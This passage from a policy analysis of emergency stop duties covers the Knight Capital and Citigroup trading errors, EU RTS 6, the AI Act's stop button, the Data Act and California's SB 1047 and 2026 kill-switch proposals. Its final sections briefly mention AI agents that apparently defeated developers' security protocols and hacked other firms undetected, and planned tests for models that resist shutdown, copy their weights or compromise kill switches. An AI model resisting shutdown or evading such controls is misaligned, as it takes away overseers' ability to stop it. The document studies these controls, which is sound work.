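The American rule does not require brokers to cancel orders already sent. It lists the errors they must keep out of the market but lets them set the thresholds, and the SEC judges, often after an accident, whether the design was reasonable. RTS 6 also requires limits on orders before they leave the firm, but it adds a requirement that the firm be able to cancel them afterward. Article 12 of RTS 6 is a performance-based rule with no numerical standard, while the American rule is largely management-based.

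### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital lost control of one of its programs. Knight handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market.

SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that ended the stream of small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it from sending orders. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

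On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

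Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

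By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC found two important gaps in Knight's written procedures. They didn't require a simple double-check of the installation, which could have prevented the accident, and they gave staff no clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money. The firm could evidently stop SMARS, since it eventually did, but nobody had decided in advance what would justify stopping it.

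Knight had reviewed its compliance with the rule in 2011 and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. A rule that requires review and certification can produce this kind of paperwork if it does not name the failures that the review must consider.

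Article 12 would have helped Knight only partly, had it applied. Cancelling the waiting orders would not have stopped SMARS from sending new ones or reversed completed trades. The duty to trace orders might have been more useful, because the account mixed positions from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. Knight had to shut down the program or cut its connection to end the episode. RTS 6 covers shutting down algorithms separately, in Article 14 on business continuity.

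### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had been subject to the kill-functionality duty for more than four years when one of its traders made a typing error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, describes the error in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

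A check of the screen did not reveal the mistake. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the unit price instead of the real price of about $7,684. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened showing the first 18 of 711 warnings. Some were for hard blocks, limits that a trader cannot override. Most were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling down. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm then began selling the shares in small pieces that it would have spread over the rest of the day.

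| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

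The controls caught most of the basket, but a hard block on the basket's total value would have caught all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but Citigroup had not installed it in London. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far, suspended only eight orders on 2 May. Citigroup had relaxed that control's limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

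The people who were supposed to watch the algorithm did not stop it. The responsible team had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because staff were on leave. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. While European markets were falling, its staff telephoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The risk team sent an e-mail about the incident at 9:31.

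By then the trader had already cancelled the basket. The trader had noticed an unexpected position in another system at 9:07, gone back and found the error. The cancellation went through at 9:10:30, "after several attempts". Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million for weak preventive controls, monitoring and testing, not for breaching the kill-functionality duty. Citigroup could cancel the orders, and the cancellation eventually worked, so the emergency control played little part in the case against the firm. Nearly all of the fourteen minutes passed before anyone knew the orders needed to be cancelled.

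The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. Testing only the whole device can miss faults too. The industry's later test of the whole blowout preventer would have missed a dead control pod in the one on the Deepwater Horizon. A shutdown control needs both kinds of test, because a fault can be in a component or in the connection between two components.

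### What the firm still decides

RTS 6 answers more of the eight questions than the American rule, though often by telling the firm to write its own answer.

| Question | RTS 6 | US Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Unexecuted orders and, under the firm's own plan, the algorithm | Erroneous or over-limit orders, before they reach the market |
| Which copies count | Orders at every venue the firm uses, clients' orders included | All orders sent through the broker's market access |
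| What triggers the stop | An undefined emergency; the firm writes a usage policy | A breach of limits that the broker sets |
| Who decides | The firm, or the venue in listed cases | Automatic controls; no one named for a shutdown |
| How fast | "Immediately", with no figure | Before the order enters the market; no time for a shutdown |
| State after the stop | No disorderly trading; the firm plans for its positions | No rule |
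| Proof that it works | Yearly tests and self-assessment | Yearly review and the chief executive's certificate |
| Who may restart | A designated employee after one kind of automatic cut-off; otherwise no rule | No rule |

The largest gap in RTS 6 concerns the decision to press the switch. It requires a policy for using the kill functionality but does not specify what the policy must contain. A firm could allow any trader to cancel orders on suspicion, or reserve the decision for a committee. A firm that presses too early gives up its trades and may disturb the market, but it can't be sure how much harm waiting will do until it is too late. People under that pressure tend to look for an explanation first, as Knight's technicians did.

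RTS 6 avoids the problem when a strategy repeats itself too often. A firm must count the repetitions, and after a set number the system has to switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. If Knight had set such a limit sensibly, it could have stopped Power Peg without anybody having to diagnose the fault. But the firm chooses the number, and a careless choice would make the limit useless.

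Open positions are harder to handle safely. Suppose an algorithm buys €10 million of shares and then sells €10 million of futures to protect against a fall in the shares' price. If someone presses the kill switch between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without the protection. If the market then falls 5%, the firm loses €500,000 because the switch stopped the hedge. Article 14 requires firms to have "alternative arrangements" for managing outstanding orders and positions and to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. It does not require them to close or hedge their positions, and selling everything at once could do more damage than holding it. Similarly, an AI agent halted between booking a new supplier and cancelling the old one would leave its owner committed to both.

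RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year. They must also check each year that their controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These stress tests must not affect live trading. The regulation does not specify what share of orders a cancellation must catch or how quickly, although it does require monitoring alerts within five seconds of an event. It may set no time limit for the kill functionality because a cancellation depends partly on the exchange's computers.

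### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, compared a sample of firms' controls with RTS 6, which is also part of UK law. The sample was ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of them understood their obligations but that compliance varied widely. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses including out-of-date or incomplete documents, inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of trade controls.

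Unclear ownership is particularly damaging to an emergency control. Without a clear owner, nobody updates the control when the firm connects to a new venue, and in an emergency two people may each assume that the other will act. The regulator asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they would make the required progress (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The FCA reviewed only ten firms and selected them itself, so the findings cannot show how common these faults are.

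In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined limits on outgoing orders across the EU, following up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's error. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built in such limits, but that practices varied and were not always robust. Its advice closely matches what went wrong in the two accidents. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, directly or by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. They should have to make some effort to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order. Firms should also compare the running total of small orders with the original order, so that an algorithm cannot loop as Power Peg did.

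The briefing also advises firms to consider retesting when they change their "kill switch logic", thresholds or alert triggers. If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, the contract should let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. These points fill some of the gaps in Article 12, but the briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it.

### Supervisors' guidance on AI

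The AI section of ESMA's briefing adds no separate kill-switch duty. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. It recommends that firms and supervisors deal with AI through two existing requirements, the annual self-assessment and the duty to have compliance staff who understand the algorithms. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, and lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that may call for new tests.

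Article 12 applies to AI systems that trade, because a firm must be able to withdraw an order whether a simple formula or a large neural network placed it. Some brokers let clients send orders directly to a market under the broker's name. RTS 6 requires these brokers to be able to stop a client's order flow, so they could cut off a client's AI agent without having any control over the model.

This approach saves supervisors from having to define what it means to switch off a model, but it works only where the harm has to pass through a channel that the firm controls. Article 12 does not cover a bank's use of AI to refuse loans or answer customers, since neither activity produces an order on a trading venue. The EU's AI Act does not currently require a stop button for algorithmic trading either. That requirement applies to high-risk uses, and ESMA points out that algorithmic trading is not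 among them, although the list is subject to annual review.

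## The stop button in the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for scoring loan applicants and ranking job candidates. One of these requirements, in a single sub-paragraph of Article 14 on human oversight, is a stop button. No company has to comply with it before December 2027.

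### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The button or procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

This wording gives sellers a lot of discretion. The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the seller of a modest system can argue that less is required. The first "or" could mean that a way to intervene is enough, even without a way to stop the system. A "similar procedure" could be a phone call to the IT department. Paragraph 3 also allows the seller either to build an oversight measure into the system or to identify one for the customer to carry out. A company might therefore leave out the button and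 explain in the manual which connection to cut.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the duty more strictly. Its guide to human oversight states that the system must have a mechanism for its "immediate deactivation", whatever its level of autonomy (AESIA, 2025). The word "immediate" does not appear in Article 14, and the guide is not binding.

### Who owes the duty, and for which systems

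The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can stop it, and the deployer must assign people to that role and give them the training and authority to act.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay".

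National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Or its intended purpose can fall within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Some systems in those areas are exempt because they do only minor work, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

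Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk group, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The Commission would also treat several AI agents as one system if they coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. If the same reasoning applies to Article 14, a button that stops one agent but leaves its partners running would not be enough.

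The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but create no duties, add some detail. Recital 73 calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, and for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The limits are the closest the Act comes to addressing a model that interferes with its own shutdown. Recital 75, on robustness, gives the example of a system that can "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects an anomaly or leaves its permitted range. This would be an automatic stop, like the deadman on an oil rig. Neither recital defines a safe state or sets a time for stopping.

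### The eight questions

| Question | What the text fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | The high-risk AI system | Whether other software may keep using its earlier outputs |
| Which copies count | The system supplied to each deployer | Whether one command must reach every deployer |
| What triggers the stop | The deployer's reason to believe there is a risk (Article 26) | How strong the evidence must be |
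| Who decides | The people the deployer assigns to oversight | Whether one of them can act alone |
| How fast | Nothing | Any time limit |
| State after the stop | "A safe state" | What that means for a given system |
| Proof that it works | General documentation and testing duties | Any test of the stop itself |
| Who may restart | Nothing | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Other articles deal with stopping a system everywhere it is used. Article 20 requires a provider that believes its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Under Article 79, a national authority can order a withdrawal or recall and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. That deadline suits a faulty appliance better than an automated decision system, because a scoring system that wrongly refuses 100 people each working day would refuse 1,500 in that time.

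For most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body checks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that standards and thresholds can settle whether a system is accurate or well documented, but that effective human oversight does not fit ordinary compliance testing. This argument applies only partly to the stop button, because it is easy to test whether the system halts on command but much harder to test whether the person in charge will notice the fault and give the command.

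AESIA suggests a method that could help with the second test. The provider can build in a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment, so the deployer can see whether its staff catch them. AESIA proposes this as a remedy for over-reliance on the system's outputs, but the deployer could also use it to measure how long staff take to stop a system that has gone wrong.

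### Halting a credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank receives 600 loan applications every working day. An AI system scores each one, and the bank's own software refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. The provider installs a new version of the AI system on Friday evening. On Monday at 11 a.m., an analyst notices that the approval rate for self-employed applicants has dropped from 60% to 5%. She presses the stop button, and the scoring program halts within a second.

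Applications keep arriving after the stop, and the bank's software still expects a score for each. If it treats a missing score as zero, it will refuse everyone, and the stop will have made the harm worse. If it treats a missing score as a pass, the bank will lend to people who cannot repay. The bank could hold all applications for staff to decide, but if staff can handle 80 a day, the queue will grow by 520 a day and reach 2,600 after a week, and some applicants will lose the house they were trying to buy. The bank could also return to last week's version, which may be the best choice for applicants. But a high-risk system would then still be running, and Article 14 does not settle whether this counts as a halt.

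The stop does not undo the decisions made since Friday, and copies of the faulty scores may remain in other programs, such as one that sets credit-card limits. Paragraph 4(d) requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but nothing connects that ability to the stop.

A usable definition of a safe state for this bank might have four parts. No score from the faulty version affects anyone after the stop, no application succeeds or fails by default, staff see urgent cases first, and someone reviews every decision made since Friday. The provider can build the first part by marking the scores as invalid. The other three depend on the bank's procedures and staff, and although the provider can recommend both under paragraph 3, it can't hire the staff.

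Article 14 still gives some guidance. It aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a provider would struggle to defend a stop that refuses every applicant. An inspector would have little basis for judging between the other options. AESIA's guide, which uses an automated system for granting public aid as one of its running examples, advises that a business continuity plan may exist to restore the process after a stop.

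### The route to a specification

Article 14 is meant to work alongside harmonised standards. As with emergency stops on machines, the law states a short essential requirement, the standards supply the detail, and a provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply.

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, write the standards for AI. They set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The committees missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, while the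 rest were still in development.

Human oversight is among the rest. It was originally going to share a document with logging and transparency, and AESIA's guide of December 2025 still referred readers to that combined draft. The committee has since split it, so that CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers record-keeping and Part 3 covers oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English text of Part 3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

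The draft addresses several of the gaps in Article 14. It has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Safe state transition". It distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover the instructions and technical documentation a provider must write. The contents list has no heading for restarting a system.

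The draft probably won't contain a number for how fast a system must stop. The reaction-time clause is in the risk management section, which suggests that each provider will work out the time from its own risk analysis. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, says the document "is not specific to any particular sector". One clause, about a page long, therefore has to cover safe states for loan scoring, exam marking and border control. It can require providers to define and test a safe state, but it can hardly define one for them.

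The committees have also shortened the procedure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry, then revision, then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards can skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and that the committee will address the comments "in the next version". The committees call this exceptional and temporary. If the oversight draft takes this route, the safe-state clause could be published unchanged despite objections made in September 2026, which the committee would not address until the second edition.

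The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are late too. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission issued only a draft, after the EU institutions had agreed in May to postpone the duties. These guidelines help a company find out whether it needs a stop button, but don't explain how the button should work. Article 96 of the Act separately requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and the Commission could use those to define a safe state.

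### The new dates and what a provider can use until then

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. The wording of the stop-button duty did not change.

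The Act will apply to systems already on the market on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so some may never have to comply. A scoring system that a bank buys in November 2027, for example, could run for years without a stop that meets Article 14. European product law normally sets requirements by a product's launch date, because factories aren't expected to rebuild old machines. This approach fits software less well because providers update it constantly, and the scope of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

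Until the oversight standard is cited, no document gives a provider the presumption of compliance for its stop button. A provider can buy the draft, which DIN lists from €105.20, and design to it at the risk that the final text will differ. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft international guide to human oversight numbered 42105, builds on an earlier specification for controlling AI systems. Under AESIA's free guide, the provider's manuals describe how to interrupt the system, and the deployer documents how much autonomy it allows the system and who supervises it.

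None of these replaces the provider's own evidence. The software company in the example could agree on a safe state with the bank, write it down, rehearse the stop on a copy of the system with a day's worth of old applications, and record the timings. That record would be useful under almost any standard the committee might adopt. If the committee fails to deliver a standard, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, with the same presumption of compliance.

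### Private bodies and public choices

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this route in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that the standards committees would do the real rule-making. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, but most consumer groups and trade unions can't. The European Parliament has no veto over the resulting standards.

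A civil society organisation made a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the organisation pointed out that the two bodies do not have to publish the names of the people who write the standards or the minutes of their meetings. It also claimed that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes.

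The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to oversee the standards bodies. But two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to do more to make the development of standards transparent. An outsider still can't easily find out who wrote a given clause.

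In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission defends the system by saying that it reviews every standard before citing it. It can refuse to cite a standard, and member states and the Parliament can formally object, although the Commission decides how to respond. Following a standard is also voluntary. Legislators have neither the time nor the knowledge to specify the fault tolerance of a stop circuit. The machinery standards suggest that the system can work well for technical questions.

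The stop button raises both technical questions and questions about who bears the harm from a failure. Engineers are the right people to decide how a scoring program confirms that it has halted. They have no special claim to decide whether loan applicants should wait three weeks or accept a decision from an older and cruder model. The Court of Justice of the EU weakened one part of the objection in March 2024, when it ruled that the public interest required access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but access to the finished text does not give the public a say in what it contains.

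### General-purpose models

The stop button requirement in Article 14 covers AI systems with a high-risk purpose. The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a separate chapter, so the requirement does not apply to the models people usually have in mind when they talk about kill switches. It would apply to a hiring tool built on one of these models, but not to the model itself.

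The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a standard, but the European Parliament's researchers note that following it gives no presumption of compliance. The Code does not require a shutdown control. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures that may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs and releasing a model in stages, but not a tested way to halt inference.

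This goes further than the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024, because it expressly mentions withdrawing a model that is already in use. But the company decides when the risk has become unacceptable, and the Code sets no deadline for withdrawal and requires no rehearsal. The Commission can also request, under Article 93, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. EU law therefore provides for something close to a shutdown order for these models but does not require providers to be able to carry it out.

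### The Data Act's stop for smart contracts

The EU had already written a more specific stop requirement for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. Article 36 of the Data Act of 2023 covers smart contracts that execute agreements to share data. The seller must ensure that a mechanism exists to stop transactions from continuing to execute, and the contract must contain internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it. If someone ends the contract, it must be possible to archive the transaction records and the code.

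Article 36 is better than Article 14 on two of the eight questions. It makes clear that the contract must stop carrying out further transactions, and it gives some concrete detail on what must be preserved after the stop. Like Article 14, it doesn't specify who may give the command or how fast the contract must respond, and it relies on harmonised standards for the detail. Blockchain developers objected that many smart contracts are valuable because nobody can stop them, so the duty would rule out that design rather than make it safer. Open-weight AI models raise the same difficulty.

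Article 36 of the Data Act began to apply on 12 September 2025. About two months later, the Commission proposed deleting it in a separate package on data law. The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's aviation-safety regulation, but not the Data Act, so it did not delete Article 36.

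## California's shutdown duty, from the 2024 bill to the 2026 proposals

The EU's stop button does not apply to general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have imposed a shutdown duty on those models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Two years later, Newsom asked a state agency how California could require a "kill switch". In November 2026 the agency recommended a kill switch, outside testing and a state power to order shutdowns.

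### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Another company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) also became the developer of a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The bill required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. It defined a full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, such as the program that turns a model into an agent.

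This goes well beyond closing the API, since it covers the developer's internal copies and also training, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not mention. Oddly, the definition's list of derivatives included copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but left out cheaper ones, although many of those would have counted as copies combined with other software.

Suppose a developer serves a covered model from its own data centre and is training a successor. A cloud company also sells access to the model, and a hospital runs a copy on its own machines. A full shutdown would stop the developer's own service and the training run but would not affect the hospital's copy. It is less clear whether the shutdown would include the cloud company's copy, because the bill never defined "controlled" and the developer may be able to withdraw that copy by contract even though the cloud company runs the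 servers.

The bill also let the developer decide when to use the shutdown capability. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's summary of the bill, says the required safety protocol had to describe when the developer would implement a full shutdown. The bill set no minimum for those conditions. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement. From 2027, a state agency would have published more specific guidance, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow. SB 1047 thus combined a bare duty with a management-based rule.

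The state could not have ordered a shutdown itself, but the Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction. The bill also allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model with $200 million of computing costs, the first fine could have reached $20 million. These fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, so a developer would not have faced one just because its shutdown control did not work.

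### The cluster operator's switch

SB 1047 also put a shutdown duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. It covered any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach the 10^26 operations of a covered model in about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to check who the customer was and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

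Like the trading venue's power to cancel a member's orders, this would have provided a second switch in case the developer's own failed. It would also have worked against a customer who had stolen the weights, if the customer used enough computing power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Someone running a stolen copy on 64 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would need about 50 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the duty would probably never have covered them. The bill didn't specify the period over which to count operations. The fine for a cluster operator's first violation was at most $50,000, which is very little for a cloud company.

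A developer carrying out a full shutdown also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company used the model to balance its grid, the developer could cut the company off with everyone else, warn it an hour ahead, or leave the company's copy running, and in each case could say it had taken the risk into account. But if the developer controlled that copy, leaving it running would not be a full shutdown under the bill's definition. The drafters recognized that stopping a model can do harm, but left the developer to decide what a safe state would be.

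### Objections, amendments and the veto

Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The shutdown duty gave open-source developers a particular reason to worry, because a company cannot recall model weights it has published. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a guide to an early version, explained that if someone built on an existing model, all the requirements fell on the original developer, so a company could have been responsible for a copy that someone else had modified.

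The final text dealt with much of this. The shutdown duty reached only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a company with an open model could comply by stopping its own servers. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was also added late. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version lists the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with no minimum cost. These changes made compliance possible for open developers, but a shutdown would leave every downloaded copy running.

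Other amendments changed how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe. Under the first drafts, a developer could claim an exemption, which also lifted the shutdown duty, if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. A revision in the California Legislature's records softened this to "reasonable assurance", and the final bill required "reasonable care" instead. The final bill also dropped the exemption, so the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, even if its developer believed it was harmless.

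The amendments did little to make the bill less vague. "Promptly" could mean ten minutes or two days. The bill also did not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, and a developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards only once a year, however often it changed its models or hosting. An auditor could have raised these problems but, without a standard for "promptly", would have had little basis for failing the developer.

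According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it focused on all large models, whatever their risk, even though smaller models could be dangerous too. R Street, a think tank critical of the bill, quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" and his demand for rules grounded in evidence. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to a later California Assembly analysis. None of these objections was specific to the shutdown duty, but the veto blocked it along with the rest of the bill.

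Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to a narrower law, *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A framework must explain how the company manages such incidents and may describe a shutdown, but SB 53 does not require the company to be capable of one. Lawmakers also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, lists the lack of an emergency response among the law's faults.

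### Newsom's request for a kill switch

In 2026, Newsom got the evidence he had asked for. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the bill he vetoed had included the kill switch.

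The order gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to state law, but imposed no duty on developers. One of the changes would require a kill switch, which the order did not define, for frontier models (the most capable ones). An independent verification organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works, whereas SB 1047 had left that check to a yearly audit of the developer's overall compliance.

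The agency worked with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the deadline. Two days later, Newsom presented the 85-page plan in Washington as a template for federal rules (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026).

### How the 2026 plan divides the work

Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that all large frontier developers must meet. Verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the state, would turn those standards into tests, and developers would have to show that they pass them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing would take place throughout training, development and deployment, and that developers' containment protocols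 must include a way to shut their models down.

*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the proposal, gives the most detail on the shutdown tests. Each developer would need a tested shutdown plan and would have to "red-team" it, or deliberately attack it to find weaknesses. The tests would cover a model that resists shutdown, a model that copies its weights elsewhere, and outsiders who get hold of the shutdown controls. Wiblin says the proposal would require kill switches that a company's own AIs cannot compromise. Under SB 1047, an auditor could have confirmed that a control existed without anyone trying to defeat it.

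Turning a standard into a test involves choices that affect the result. A standard might, for example, require every group of servers to stop producing output within 15 minutes of a command. A developer might have 400 groups, 20 of which fail to stop because they run an old version of the software. A verifier that tests 20 groups at random would have about a 35% chance of missing the fault, and would have to test 55 to bring that chance below 5%. If the state's standard does not fix the sample size, the verifier will choose it, and a developer that can pick its verifier may prefer one that tests 20.

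The developer would have to prove that it met the standards. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. This would close the loophole in the American trading rule that Knight Capital's review of its own controls exposed.

### The verification organisations

California had already begun to build this system in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for certifying verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. The executive order gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to apply. The November recommendations would make oversight by these organisations mandatory for large frontier developers.

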